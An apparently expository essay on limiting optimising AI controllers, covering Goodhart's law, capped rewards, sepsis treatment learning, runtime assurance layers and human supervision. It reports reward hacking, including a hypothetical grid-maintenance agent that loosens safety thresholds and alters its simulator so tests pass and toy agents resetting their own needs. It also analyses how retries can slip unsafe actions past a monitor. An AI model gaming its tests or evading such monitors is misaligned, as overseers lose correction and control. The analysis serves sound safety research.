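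Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use recent mathematical results to ask when selecting for a measured score stops giving people what they want. Let *M* be the score, *G* what people want, and *M* − *G* the gap. The results suggest that the outcome depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in *G* or in the gap. If they are more common in *G*, selecting for *M* keeps helping. If they are more common in the gap, the top scorers are increasingly the cases where the measure is most wrong, and further selection can make *G* worse. Nobody can write *G* down for a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can find the turning point in advance. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early.

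The mathematics covers only particular families of distributions, so Maier and colleagues' view that the harmful case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI is a judgement, not a theorem. It is less convincing for insulin, where doctors can measure part of the gap by counting seizures and hospital admissions without relying on the sensor. Maier and colleagues also argue that training never fully achieves its stated objective, because data, computing power and models are finite. They present this as a danger, but falling short of a flawed objective can also be protective, which is why stopping early might work.

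Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove that the danger grows with ability. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Their agent knows its environment fully and picks whatever plan scores highest on an imperfect copy of people's preferences. To keep results above a safety threshold *V*, that copy must contain at least

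(1/*p*) · [ *V* log₂(*V*/*ε*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *ε*)) ]

bits of information about the real preferences. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome. The number *ε* is close to the value people would get if the agent pursued a random goal.

With *V* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs. Marklund and colleagues get impossibly large amounts because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe plan has to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*, so terabytes would require good outcomes to be almost inconceivably rare. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other.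 A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share a value, but one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. Neither assumption suits insulin control, since anyone who knows that a glucose level of 115 mg/dL is good can infer that 116 is too.

The reasoning is more persuasive for a system with wide authority. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be fairly harmless, because it would be very unlikely to write a change that anyone would accept. They also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can be better than doing nothing, however little information the objective contains.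 But the proof shows only that a suitable objective and limit exist, not how to find them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a broader objection to what he calls the "standard model", in which people define an objective and a machine pursues it. He counts the cost functions of control theory as part of this model, so his objection also applies to a fixed setpoint. Russell argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely, and that a capable enough machine with a fixed objective will try to stop anyone from interfering. He proposes that the machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence of it.

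An example shows why this might make a machine accept correction. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the action and the person blocks it whenever it is bad, the average is 6, so the machine does best by leaving the person in charge. This depends on the person knowing better than the machine whether the action is good. If the person approved or blocked at random with equal probability, the average would be −1, and the machine would do better to do nothing.

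Harry Klopf, an early theorist of reinforcement learning, made the opposite complaint, that holding a target is too modest. He argued in 1982 that theories of homeostasis, the body's way of keeping quantities such as temperature steady, were too limiting to explain intelligence. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he favoured "heterostasis", in which a system maximises something with no set limit. He may be right about intelligence, but most life-critical controllers don't need to discover anything. A patient doesn't benefit when an insulin pump finds a new way to reach 110 mg/dL. Klopf's point matters more where nobody knows which target is right.

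### Rewards that run out

If limitless reward is the problem, designers could offer a reward that runs out. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the usual formula:

*r* = *β* (*D*before − *D*after)

The drive *D* measures how far the system is from its setpoints, and *β* is a scaling constant. The system gains reward for getting closer and loses it for drifting away. If *D* starts at 100, no behaviour can gain more than 100*β* in total, because any reward for returning after drifting away only offsets what the system lost by drifting.

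*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves that maximising this kind of reward is equivalent to minimising the distance from the setpoints over time. The proof holds only if later rewards count for less. Otherwise, a system that closed the gap at once and one that closed it after ten steps would both receive 100*β*. If each step cuts the value of a reward by 10%, the slower system receives about 35*β*.

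*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a capped reward prevents reward hacking in simple grid worlds. In one of them, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it could earn up to 0.75 in total for relieving three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

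Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 with it. In a second world, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents with the reset action failed even though the cap had removed the incentive to abandon the task. They collected a total reward of about 0.7, while the best route to the goal, which used the reset once or twice, earned at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked.

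Metoyer's explanation, which he didn't test, is that an agent acting almost at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low and collect nearly the whole cap. The frequent small rewards then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The trained agents' choices did remain close to random. Charging for each reset solved the problem once the price was high enough:

| Cost of each reset | Runs that learned the task |
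|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 |

Without needs, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, so the extra reward greatly improved learning when the agent couldn't tamper with it and made learning worse when it could. Metoyer also looked for agents that exploited the needs through their actions in the world, by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents did this in the first world. In the second, none were still doing it at the end of training.

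The evidence comes from two toy worlds and one learning algorithm, and 9 of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed, including his prediction that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1. The agents' failure was also easy to see, and no company would sell a controller that can't do its job. The more useful lesson is that a cap on reward doesn't replace a barrier between the controller and the measurement that determines its reward. An insulin controller with permission to recalibrate its own glucose sensor would have the equivalent of the agents' reset action.

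### Learning to treat sepsis

Some treatments have no obvious setpoint. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too little of either can starve organs of blood, and too much can also do harm. Doctors disagree about the best balance, so a system that learned it from patient outcomes could be more valuable than one that held a fixed target.

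Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built such a system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if not. For each state, the program found the combination with the highest expected reward.

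The team then tested the program on about 79,000 admissions from a second database. It estimated that the program's choices had a higher value than the doctors' and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended. On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The program had not treated any patient in either database. To estimate how its patients would have fared, researchers have to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to make the decisions it would have made. Treatment over 72 hours involves 18 decisions. If doctors agree with the program 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 1.8% of patients match throughout, or about 300 of the 17,083. If they agree half the time, the expected number is less than one. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but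 the estimate still depends mostly on a small group of patients. The problem is worst where the program departs furthest from normal practice, which is also where doctors might learn something from it. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as a key difficulty of learning from a fixed set of records.

Records also omit much of what doctors see, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A doctor who notices that a patient's skin has turned cold and mottled may give more vasopressor, and that patient is also more likely to die. If the database doesn't include the skin's condition, the drug looks harmful. Patients whose doses match the program's may likewise do well because their cases are straightforward. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns about both hidden information and small effective samples. Goodhart's law also applies,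 because Komorowski's team trained 500 candidate models and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of value. A cautious estimate guards against luck, but not against an error that all the estimates share.

Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors made in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth. They then retrained the system with a reward that penalised such decisions. This is evidence that the AI Clinician avoids certain known mistakes, but it is not evidence that the system saves lives.

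The CLOVERS trial (2023) tested a similar shift in treatment, without AI. It randomly assigned 1,563 patients to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial doesn't support the AI Clinician's average recommendation, though the system tailors doses to each patient and could still be right about individuals.

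Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the first. Their program learned a rule that adds it earlier and to more patients than doctors did. Where doctors had acted as the rule advised, the odds of death in hospital were about 19% lower. This evidence is stronger because a single decision is much easier to match than 18 pairs of doses. But doctors still chose who received the drug, and only a randomized trial could rule out that they chose patients who would have done better anyway.

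### What a fixed setpoint cannot do

A controller that holds a setpoint can't detect that the setpoint is wrong. If a patient needs a glucose target of 140 mg/dL and the insulin pump is set to 110, a more precise controller will keep the patient closer to the wrong level. Correcting the setpoint takes information from outside the loop, such as a run of night-time lows that a doctor notices at a check-up.

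The controller cannot detect a false sensor reading from the error alone. If glucose is 60 and the sensor reads 120, a pump with a target of 110 calculates a small positive error and keeps delivering insulin. A predictive model helps a little, because the controller can compare the reading with the model's forecast. But a mismatch might mean a faulty sensor, a blocked tube or an unannounced snack, and each requires a different response.

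A setpoint also doesn't specify how to trade one harm against another. A simple loop could hold a sepsis patient's blood pressure at a chosen value by adjusting the vasopressor. If the patient needed ever more of the drug, the loop would keep raising the dose, even as the narrowed vessels cut off blood to the fingers or the gut. An engineer can cap the dose, but someone has to choose that limit too.

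A learned system can help choose the setpoint without running the control loop. It could recommend a blood-pressure target for each patient from a range approved by doctors, while a simple controller held the target and stayed under the dose cap. At worst, a poor recommendation would hold the patient at the worst target in the range, so doctors could judge that risk by examining the range instead of the learned system. They would give up any benefit from targets outside the range, and a false pressure reading would still affect both the recommendation and the dose.

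## How can a simple verified layer limit a controller that cannot itself be verified?

A dose cap or an approved range of targets restricts a learned system without anyone needing to understand how it reaches its decisions. Engineers can't check every output of a large neural network, but they can check a small program that sits between the network and the equipment. The program can be a one-line cap or a complete second controller. The more freedom the program leaves the network, the more the program's designers have to know about the physical system being controlled.

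### Fixed limits

The plainest layer limits the size of each command, how fast commands grow and how much they add up to. Suppose an insulin program may give at most 0.5 units every five minutes, may raise the dose by at most 0.2 units from one step to the next, and may give at most 3.2 units in any 45 minutes. A faulty controller then asks for 2 units at every step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
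|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units requested | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Units delivered | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The person receives 3.4 units instead of 20. The rate limit applies only to increases, because a controller must always be able to stop insulin immediately.

These limits do not change with the patient's glucose. By a common clinical rule of thumb, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 45 mg/dL in someone who uses 40 units a day. The permitted 3.2 units would bring a reading of 260 down to about 116, but would cause a dangerous low if the reading were 140. A cap low enough to be safe at 140 would prevent the controller from giving enough insulin at 260.

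### Independent protection layers

Chemical plants and refineries have a shutdown system separate from the ordinary controls, with its own sensors, logic and valves. A turbine's overspeed trip serves the same purpose. Engineers call such a device an independent protection layer if it can prevent an accident by itself, regardless of what caused the problem or whether the other layers work.

The international standard for these systems in process plants, IEC 61511, sets target failure rates called safety integrity levels:

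| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Designers estimate how often an accident will get past every layer by multiplying the controller's failure rate by each layer's chance of failing. Suppose a reactor's temperature control fails dangerously once every 10 years. The operator misses the alarm one time in 10, the shutdown system fails one time in 200, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The reactor then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 times a year, or once in two million years.

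The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a fifth of the control failures come from a temperature sensor that the alarm and the shutdown system also use. In those cases only the relief valve is left, so the reactor bursts at least 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 5,000 years, which is 400 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

The product also includes the controller's failure rate, so the designers can't ignore the controller entirely. IEC 61511 doesn't let them assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good its record. That rule suits a neural network nobody can verify. But the table applies only to shutdown systems that are needed no more than about once a year. If a learned controller kept the reactor so close to its limits that the shutdown system tripped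 it every month, the table would no longer apply.

### Switching to a backup controller

Shutting down is costly, and some plants have no safe way to stop. The Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, hands control to a simpler controller instead. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller while it operates and correcting or replacing its commands before the plant breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the basic cycle:

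1. The main controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the plant would reach under that command by the next check.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, a switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

The timing in step 3 is the hard part. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²). Stopping takes *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor must act while the wall is at least 50 metres away. At 30 metres the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

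Engineers therefore distinguish states that are acceptable now from the safe set, the states from which harm can still be avoided with the actions that remain available. With *d* as the distance to the wall and *τ* as the delay, the car is in the safe set when

*h* = *d* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

At 20 m/s and 50 metres, *h* is exactly zero. If the monitor checked only the current state, ten times a second, it might find the car at 51 metres on one check and at 49 on the next, when it would be too late. The monitor therefore has to predict one step ahead.

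Insulin has a stopping distance too, because insulin already under the skin goes on working after the pump stops. With the same rule of thumb, and leaving out food, a rough safe set for avoiding lows is

*h* = *g* − 45 · *I* − 70 ≥ 0

where *g* is glucose and *I* the units still active. At 160 mg/dL with no active insulin, *h* is 90. At 160 with two active units, *h* is zero and the pump should give no more.

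Simplex can be proved safe because the backup keeps the plant in the safe set from any state in that set, and the monitor blocks every command that would take the plant out. A plant that starts in the set therefore stays there, whatever the main controller proposes. The main difficulty is finding the safe set. A formula like the car's is rarely available for a complicated plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods for deriving one can give a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the backup at every check to see whether it would bring the plant to a small region already known to be safe. This takes more computation, and the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts.

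Because of the simulation, the backup doesn't have to be verified software either. If the backup fails to find a new safe route, the plant can follow the last one that passed the check. So a neural network could propose the escape routes, as long as verified code tests each one.

If the safe set is too small, the monitor switches to the backup too early and wastes the main controller's ability. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce this waste on a wheeled robot that follows a path. They calculated safe sets in advance for many ranges of conditions, and the monitor combined those that fitted the current conditions. It could also choose among several backups. The robot stayed safe when the team injected faults and when a network trained to copy demonstrations drove it.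 The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. However, the robot's safe set involves only two quantities, sideways error and heading error, and the calculation becomes much harder as the number of quantities grows.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the car is back inside the safe set, the system may switch between full braking and acceleration several times a second. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as a fixed delay passing or a person giving approval.

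### Correcting the command

A control barrier function avoids the sudden switch by tightening the limit as the plant nears the edge of its safe set. It lets *h* fall, but never faster than in proportion to its current value:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

If the car holds its speed during the braking delay, *h* falls at the rate *v* + (*v*/*a*)*u*, where *u* is the commanded acceleration. The condition then becomes

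*u* ≤ *a* (*γh*/*v* − 1)

The filter sends the command closest to the one requested that meets this condition. Here is what each method does at 20 m/s, with *γ* = 1 per second, if the main controller asks to accelerate by 1 m/s²:

| Distance to the wall | *h* | Highest acceleration the condition allows | Simplex sends | Barrier filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 | +1 | 0 |
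| 60 m | 10 m | −2.5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| 50 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each row is a separate case, since a car under the filter would have slowed down before it reached 60 metres. Full braking meets the condition anywhere in the safe set, so the filter can always find a command that meets it. The filter brakes more smoothly than a switch but intervenes sooner. Raising *γ* to 5 would let the car hold its speed until 54 metres, but the braking would be almost as abrupt as with a switch.

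When a machine has several commands and several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the smallest change to the requested commands that keeps the machine within all the limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a working example at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers upload code to drive a group of small robots. A barrier filter stops the robots from colliding, so the staff don't have to check each uploaded program.

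Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters remove chatter, the rapid flipping between commands that wears out equipment, but Jäger and colleagues say that the filters cause it, because small fluctuations near the edge keep turning the constraint on and off. In the car example, the amount of chatter seems to depend on *γ*. If the distance reading wobbles by a metre, the permitted acceleration changes by 0.25 m/s² when *γ* is 1 and by 1.25 m/s² when *γ* is 5. A Simplex switch without a latch could jump from +1 to −5 m/s² over the same metre.

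More seriously, two limits can conflict. Suppose a truck follows so closely that the car can't safely brake harder than 3 m/s². At 50 metres from the wall, no command satisfies both limits. The optimisation then has no solution, and the designers need a rule for which limit to break.

### Limiting the target

A reference governor leaves the commands alone and edits the setpoint. Suppose an AI system recommends temperatures for a reactor and an ordinary controller holds them. The governor moves the applied target *v* only part of the way towards the recommended target *r*:

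*v*(*k*) = *v*(*k*−1) + *κ* (*r* − *v*(*k*−1))

At each step, the governor picks the largest *κ* between 0 and 1 that keeps all the predicted states within limits. Suppose the target is 60 °C, the AI recommends 90, the limit is 85, and the temperature overshoots every change in target by 20%. Going straight to 90 would produce a peak of 96. The largest permitted *κ* is 25/36, or about 0.69, which sets the target to 80.8 and puts the peak at exactly 85. Once the temperature settles, the governor can raise the target to 84.3, and later steps bring it ever closer to 85.

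If no increase is safe, the governor sets *κ* to 0 and keeps the old target. This fallback is sound as long as the predictions were right, because the reactor continues on a course that already passed the check. But the governor has to predict how the whole loop will respond, including the controller inside it, so it can restrict an AI system that recommends targets, but an unpredictable AI system inside the loop would make its predictions unreliable.

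The fallback can also fail when the model used for prediction changes during operation. If new data showed an overshoot of 40% just after the governor chose 80.8, the predicted peak would be 89. Keeping the peak within the limit would require a target of 77.9, but the formula can only produce values between 80.8 and 90. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) lets the governor search outside this interval and, if no target is safe, choose one mainly to minimize the predicted violation. This method enforced the limits in simulations, including one of a fluid-flow equation with 100 variables, but the paper does not prove that it always will, so the method lacks the original governor's guarantee.

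### Blocking actions

Some controllers choose from a list of actions, such as opening a valve or changing lanes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield for these controllers, a program that blocks any action that could lead to a rule violation. The rules can involve time, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

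The method treats safety as a game against the environment. A computer first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked state, and repeats this step until no new states are marked. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked state.

In a simple example, a car on a track of squares can change its speed by one each turn, and then moves as many squares as its new speed. From speed 3, hard braking takes it 2 squares, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 free squares to stop. With 6 free squares, the shield lets the car hold its speed or brake. With 5, it must brake, because holding its speed would leave only 2 free squares when it needs 3.

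A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Both methods can protect the system during training as well as in use, which matters because reinforcement learning makes many mistakes before it succeeds. The guarantee depends on a model that includes everything the environment might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates this model for small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training begins. One world has a slippery floor, so the software uses the probability of ever touching lava to compute the shield, and the user sets how strict the shield should be. The software can generate such a model because the grid world is itself a program, but nobody has a complete program for a hospital ward or a motorway.

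The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | What its designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The size, rate or total of the commands | Which commands are tolerable in every state |
| Shutdown system | Whether the plant runs | A threshold, and that stopping is safe |
| Simplex | Which controller is in charge | The states from which the backup can recover |
| Barrier filter | The command, as little as possible | A formula for the safe set, and how commands affect it |
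| Reference governor | The target | How the whole loop responds to a new target |
| Shield | The list of available actions | Everything that could follow each action |

### Replacing the AI

These layers are attractive mainly because their safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. If so, a company could update its neural network every month without proving the whole system safe again.

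Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when this promise holds, and show that one natural design breaks it. In that design, the monitor tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. That may sound tolerable. But many AI planners try again after a rejection, or generate several options and use one that passes. If every option is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

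1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

after *k* attempts. This is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The AI doesn't have to be trying to beat the monitor. The result is less drastic if the monitor tends to make the same error every time, and with fully dependent errors the chance stays at 5%. But the designers would have to know how the errors are related, and a new AI with more varied proposals could change that.

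The verified layer should compute the whole set of permitted actions from the measurements, without relying on anything the AI supplies. The worst possible AI will choose an unsafe action if the set contains one, but no AI can get an unsafe action through if the set contains none, however often it tries. Limiting the chance that the set contains any unsafe action is therefore both necessary and sufficient to limit accepted unsafe actions for every AI.

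Two more conditions extend the guarantee to a whole period of operation. The AI must have no other route to the equipment, and the designers must have shown in advance that the backup and the permitted actions keep the plant safe. The probability of a violation is then at most

Γ + Σ *ε* + *η*

Here Γ is the chance that the monitor's estimate of the plant's state is ever wrong by more than its stated margin. Each *ε* is the chance that the monitor miscalculates the permitted set at one step, and *η* is the risk left over in the designers' advance proof. The *ε* term grows with every decision. An insulin pump makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so an *ε* of one in a million adds up to about a 10% chance of a miscalculation each year. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a calculation with no randomness, which makes *ε* zero.

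The other conditions are also easy to break. For example, a company might let the AI skip the check when it reports high confidence. The guarantee would then no longer hold, because the worst possible AI would always report high confidence.

Within its assumptions, the theorem holds even if the AI has exact information about the plant's true state and how the monitor works, and even if the AI changes halfway through. An AI model may have information about its monitor, but that doesn't help it against a monitor that meets these assumptions.

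But *η* has to hold for every AI too, including one that triggers the backup constantly. Suppose the backup relies on a valve that sticks one time in 200, independently each time. If an AI needs the backup once in ten years, the chance of a failure in those ten years is 0.5%. If its replacement needs the backup every month, the chance over ten years is about 45%. The software proof would still hold for the new AI, but the hardware estimate would not unless the engineers had assumed constant use from the start. They should at least record how often each new version triggers the backup. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in the main controller and can't replace it.

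### What the sensors cannot tell apart

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no monitor can escape. Suppose a dose is safe if glucose is 120 and unsafe if it is 60, and the sensor sometimes gives similar readings in both cases. Let *α* be the chance of permitting the dose when it is unsafe and *β* the chance of blocking it when it is safe. Let *δ* measure how well the readings distinguish the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

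*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

If *δ* is 0.2 and the monitor permits 95% of safe doses, it must also permit at least 75% of unsafe ones. To permit only 1% of unsafe doses, it must block at least 79% of safe ones. More computing power or a cleverer AI monitor wouldn't help, because the readings don't contain enough information to distinguish safe doses from unsafe ones.

Designers can still avoid the choice. They may be able to show in advance that the dangerous state can't arise, restrict the controller to actions that are safe in both states, or switch to the backup. A second glucose sensor would also help by raising *δ*.

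Sensors can also fail outright. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that check whether each component still sends its regular signal and whether its readings are plausible. Designers must decide what happens when a check fails. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters stays inactive if equipment it relies on has failed, which makes sense when a trained pilot is flying. If the main controller is an unverified AI, the same choice would leave it with no limit. A failed check should then trigger the backup, which has to work without the failed sensor.

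### Wrong models

The safety proof holds only if the car's brakes can deliver the 5 m/s² used to calculate the safe set. On a wet road they might deliver 2.5. The monitor would still act at 50 metres, the car would cover 10 metres before braking, and it would hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

The usual response is to design for the worst case. A monitor that assumes braking of only 2.5 m/s² acts at 90 metres, even on dry roads. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan, 2022) describes a reference governor that tightens its limits by a proven bound on the difference between the model and the plant. If the reactor could be 3 degrees hotter than predicted, the governor lowers the 85-degree limit to 82. If it could be 25 degrees hotter, the governor could never raise the target above 60. *Less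 Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the set of permitted targets shrinks as the possible disturbance grows, and eventually becomes empty.

Both groups reduce the margin they need by estimating the disturbance during operation and cancelling it, so the margin only has to cover what the estimate misses. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues apply this in simulation to an aircraft with ice building up on its wings. The approach works best when the disturbance changes slowly, as icing does, and less well when it changes suddenly, as when a car goes from dry road to black ice within a metre. Both methods require a known bound on how fast the disturbance can change.

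### Nowhere safe to go

A backup controller can stop a car or land a drone, but for plants that can't stop, it needs a pattern it can repeat safely. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for aeroplanes and certain orbits for spacecraft. A circling aeroplane is safe only until its fuel runs low, so the safe set has to include fuel as well as position and speed. An insulin pump can't stay off for long either, and its default rate could make low blood sugar worse. The backup for such a plant can only gain time, and the designers must say how much time and who will use that time.

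### Needless interventions

A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will interrupt the controller about every 28 hours. A lift door that reopens for no reason only delays passengers by a few seconds, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause the kind of crash the monitor is meant to prevent. False alarms also lead people to switch the protection off. Reducing them usually means intervening later or missing more dangers, so designers have to set both error rates according to the consequences of each error.

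The layer also adds parts that can fail and code that an attacker could exploit. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller could do the job. An engineer who can meet the requirements with a PID loop should use that instead of a guarded neural network.

### Several layers at once

Layers that each work correctly can also conflict with one another. An aircraft might have one function to avoid the ground and another to keep it out of forbidden airspace. Each has its own monitor and escape manoeuvre, and both may trigger at once. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while climbing away from a hillside. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it costs far more and takes longer to develop.

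The same thing happens when separate controllers share a plant. Suppose two AI systems each feed gas into a pipe rated for 100 units, and each has a verified limit of 60. Both can obey their limits and still put 120 units into the pipe. Wan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a single gate between the AI and the equipment. The engineers could lower each limit to 50, which wastes capacity whenever one system is idle, or send both sets of commands through a shared gate, whose failure would affect both systems.

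## Can a human supervisor be relied on, and when should the machine overrule the human?

Verified limits don't cover every failure, and designers usually leave the rest to a person. That works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and acts before harm occurs. People often fail at this, so in a few situations engineers have given the machine priority instead. Doing so has saved pilots, but it has also led to two airliner crashes.

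### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, made the classic argument against relying on a human supervisor. Bainbridge begins with designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much as possible. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

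The second premise is that taking over requires skill, and that skill fades without practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and oscillate around the target. After months of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner, and may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

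A human supervisor also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over because of an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Bainbridge argues that an operator can't be relied on to watch the system and call an expert when needed, because even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm has to detect them instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person can, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results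 look acceptable.

The half-hour limit on sustained attention is overstated. It rests on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and the miss rate barely rose after that. But Mackworth's participants had 12 jumps to find every half hour, while the supervisor of a good controller might wait months for one failure.

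The most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. If an automated controller needs help once every 1,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year gets real practice about twice a year. If engineers improve the controller so that it needs help once every 100,000 hours, the same operator gets practice about once every 55 years.

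Bainbridge argues that how far a human operator can be relied on depends on how quickly a failure develops. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. With somewhat less time, an operator can carry out a few responses practised in a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

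Pilots face the same loss of skill. A US aviation safety committee has warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground (reported in Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

### Experiments on complacency and takeover

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for another.

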